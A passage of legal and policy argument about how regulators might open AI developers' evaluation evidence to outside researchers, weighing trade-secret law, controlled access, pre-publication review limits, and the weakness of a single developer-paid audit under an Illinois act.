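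Kapczynski's *The Public History of Trade Secrets* gives this objection a legal basis. Drawing on several largely forgotten Supreme Court cases, it argues that governments can require companies to disclose secrets as a condition of taking part in a market. If courts accepted that principle, legislatures would have less need for controlled access as a compromise with trade secret owners. But more recent decisions, such as *Horne*, make it uncertain whether courts would accept it.

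One argument against publishing everything is that some evidence, such as live test questions and accurate weapons advice, has to stay closed to the public even if the law allows its release. Few people could check thousands of raw transcripts, so most would still depend on experts. The public has better grounds for trust if several groups with different interests can examine the same file and publish conflicting conclusions.

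That reply holds only if the terms of access leave researchers free to criticize. Morten would allow agencies to review researchers' work before publication. For AI evidence, the statute should limit this review to removing dangerous details, set a short deadline for it, and give the developer no veto. The regulator should also publish its reasons for refusing an applicant and let the applicant appeal. An audit under the Illinois act offers less protection, because the developer chooses and pays the one firm that reads the evidence, and nobody else can repeat that firm's work.
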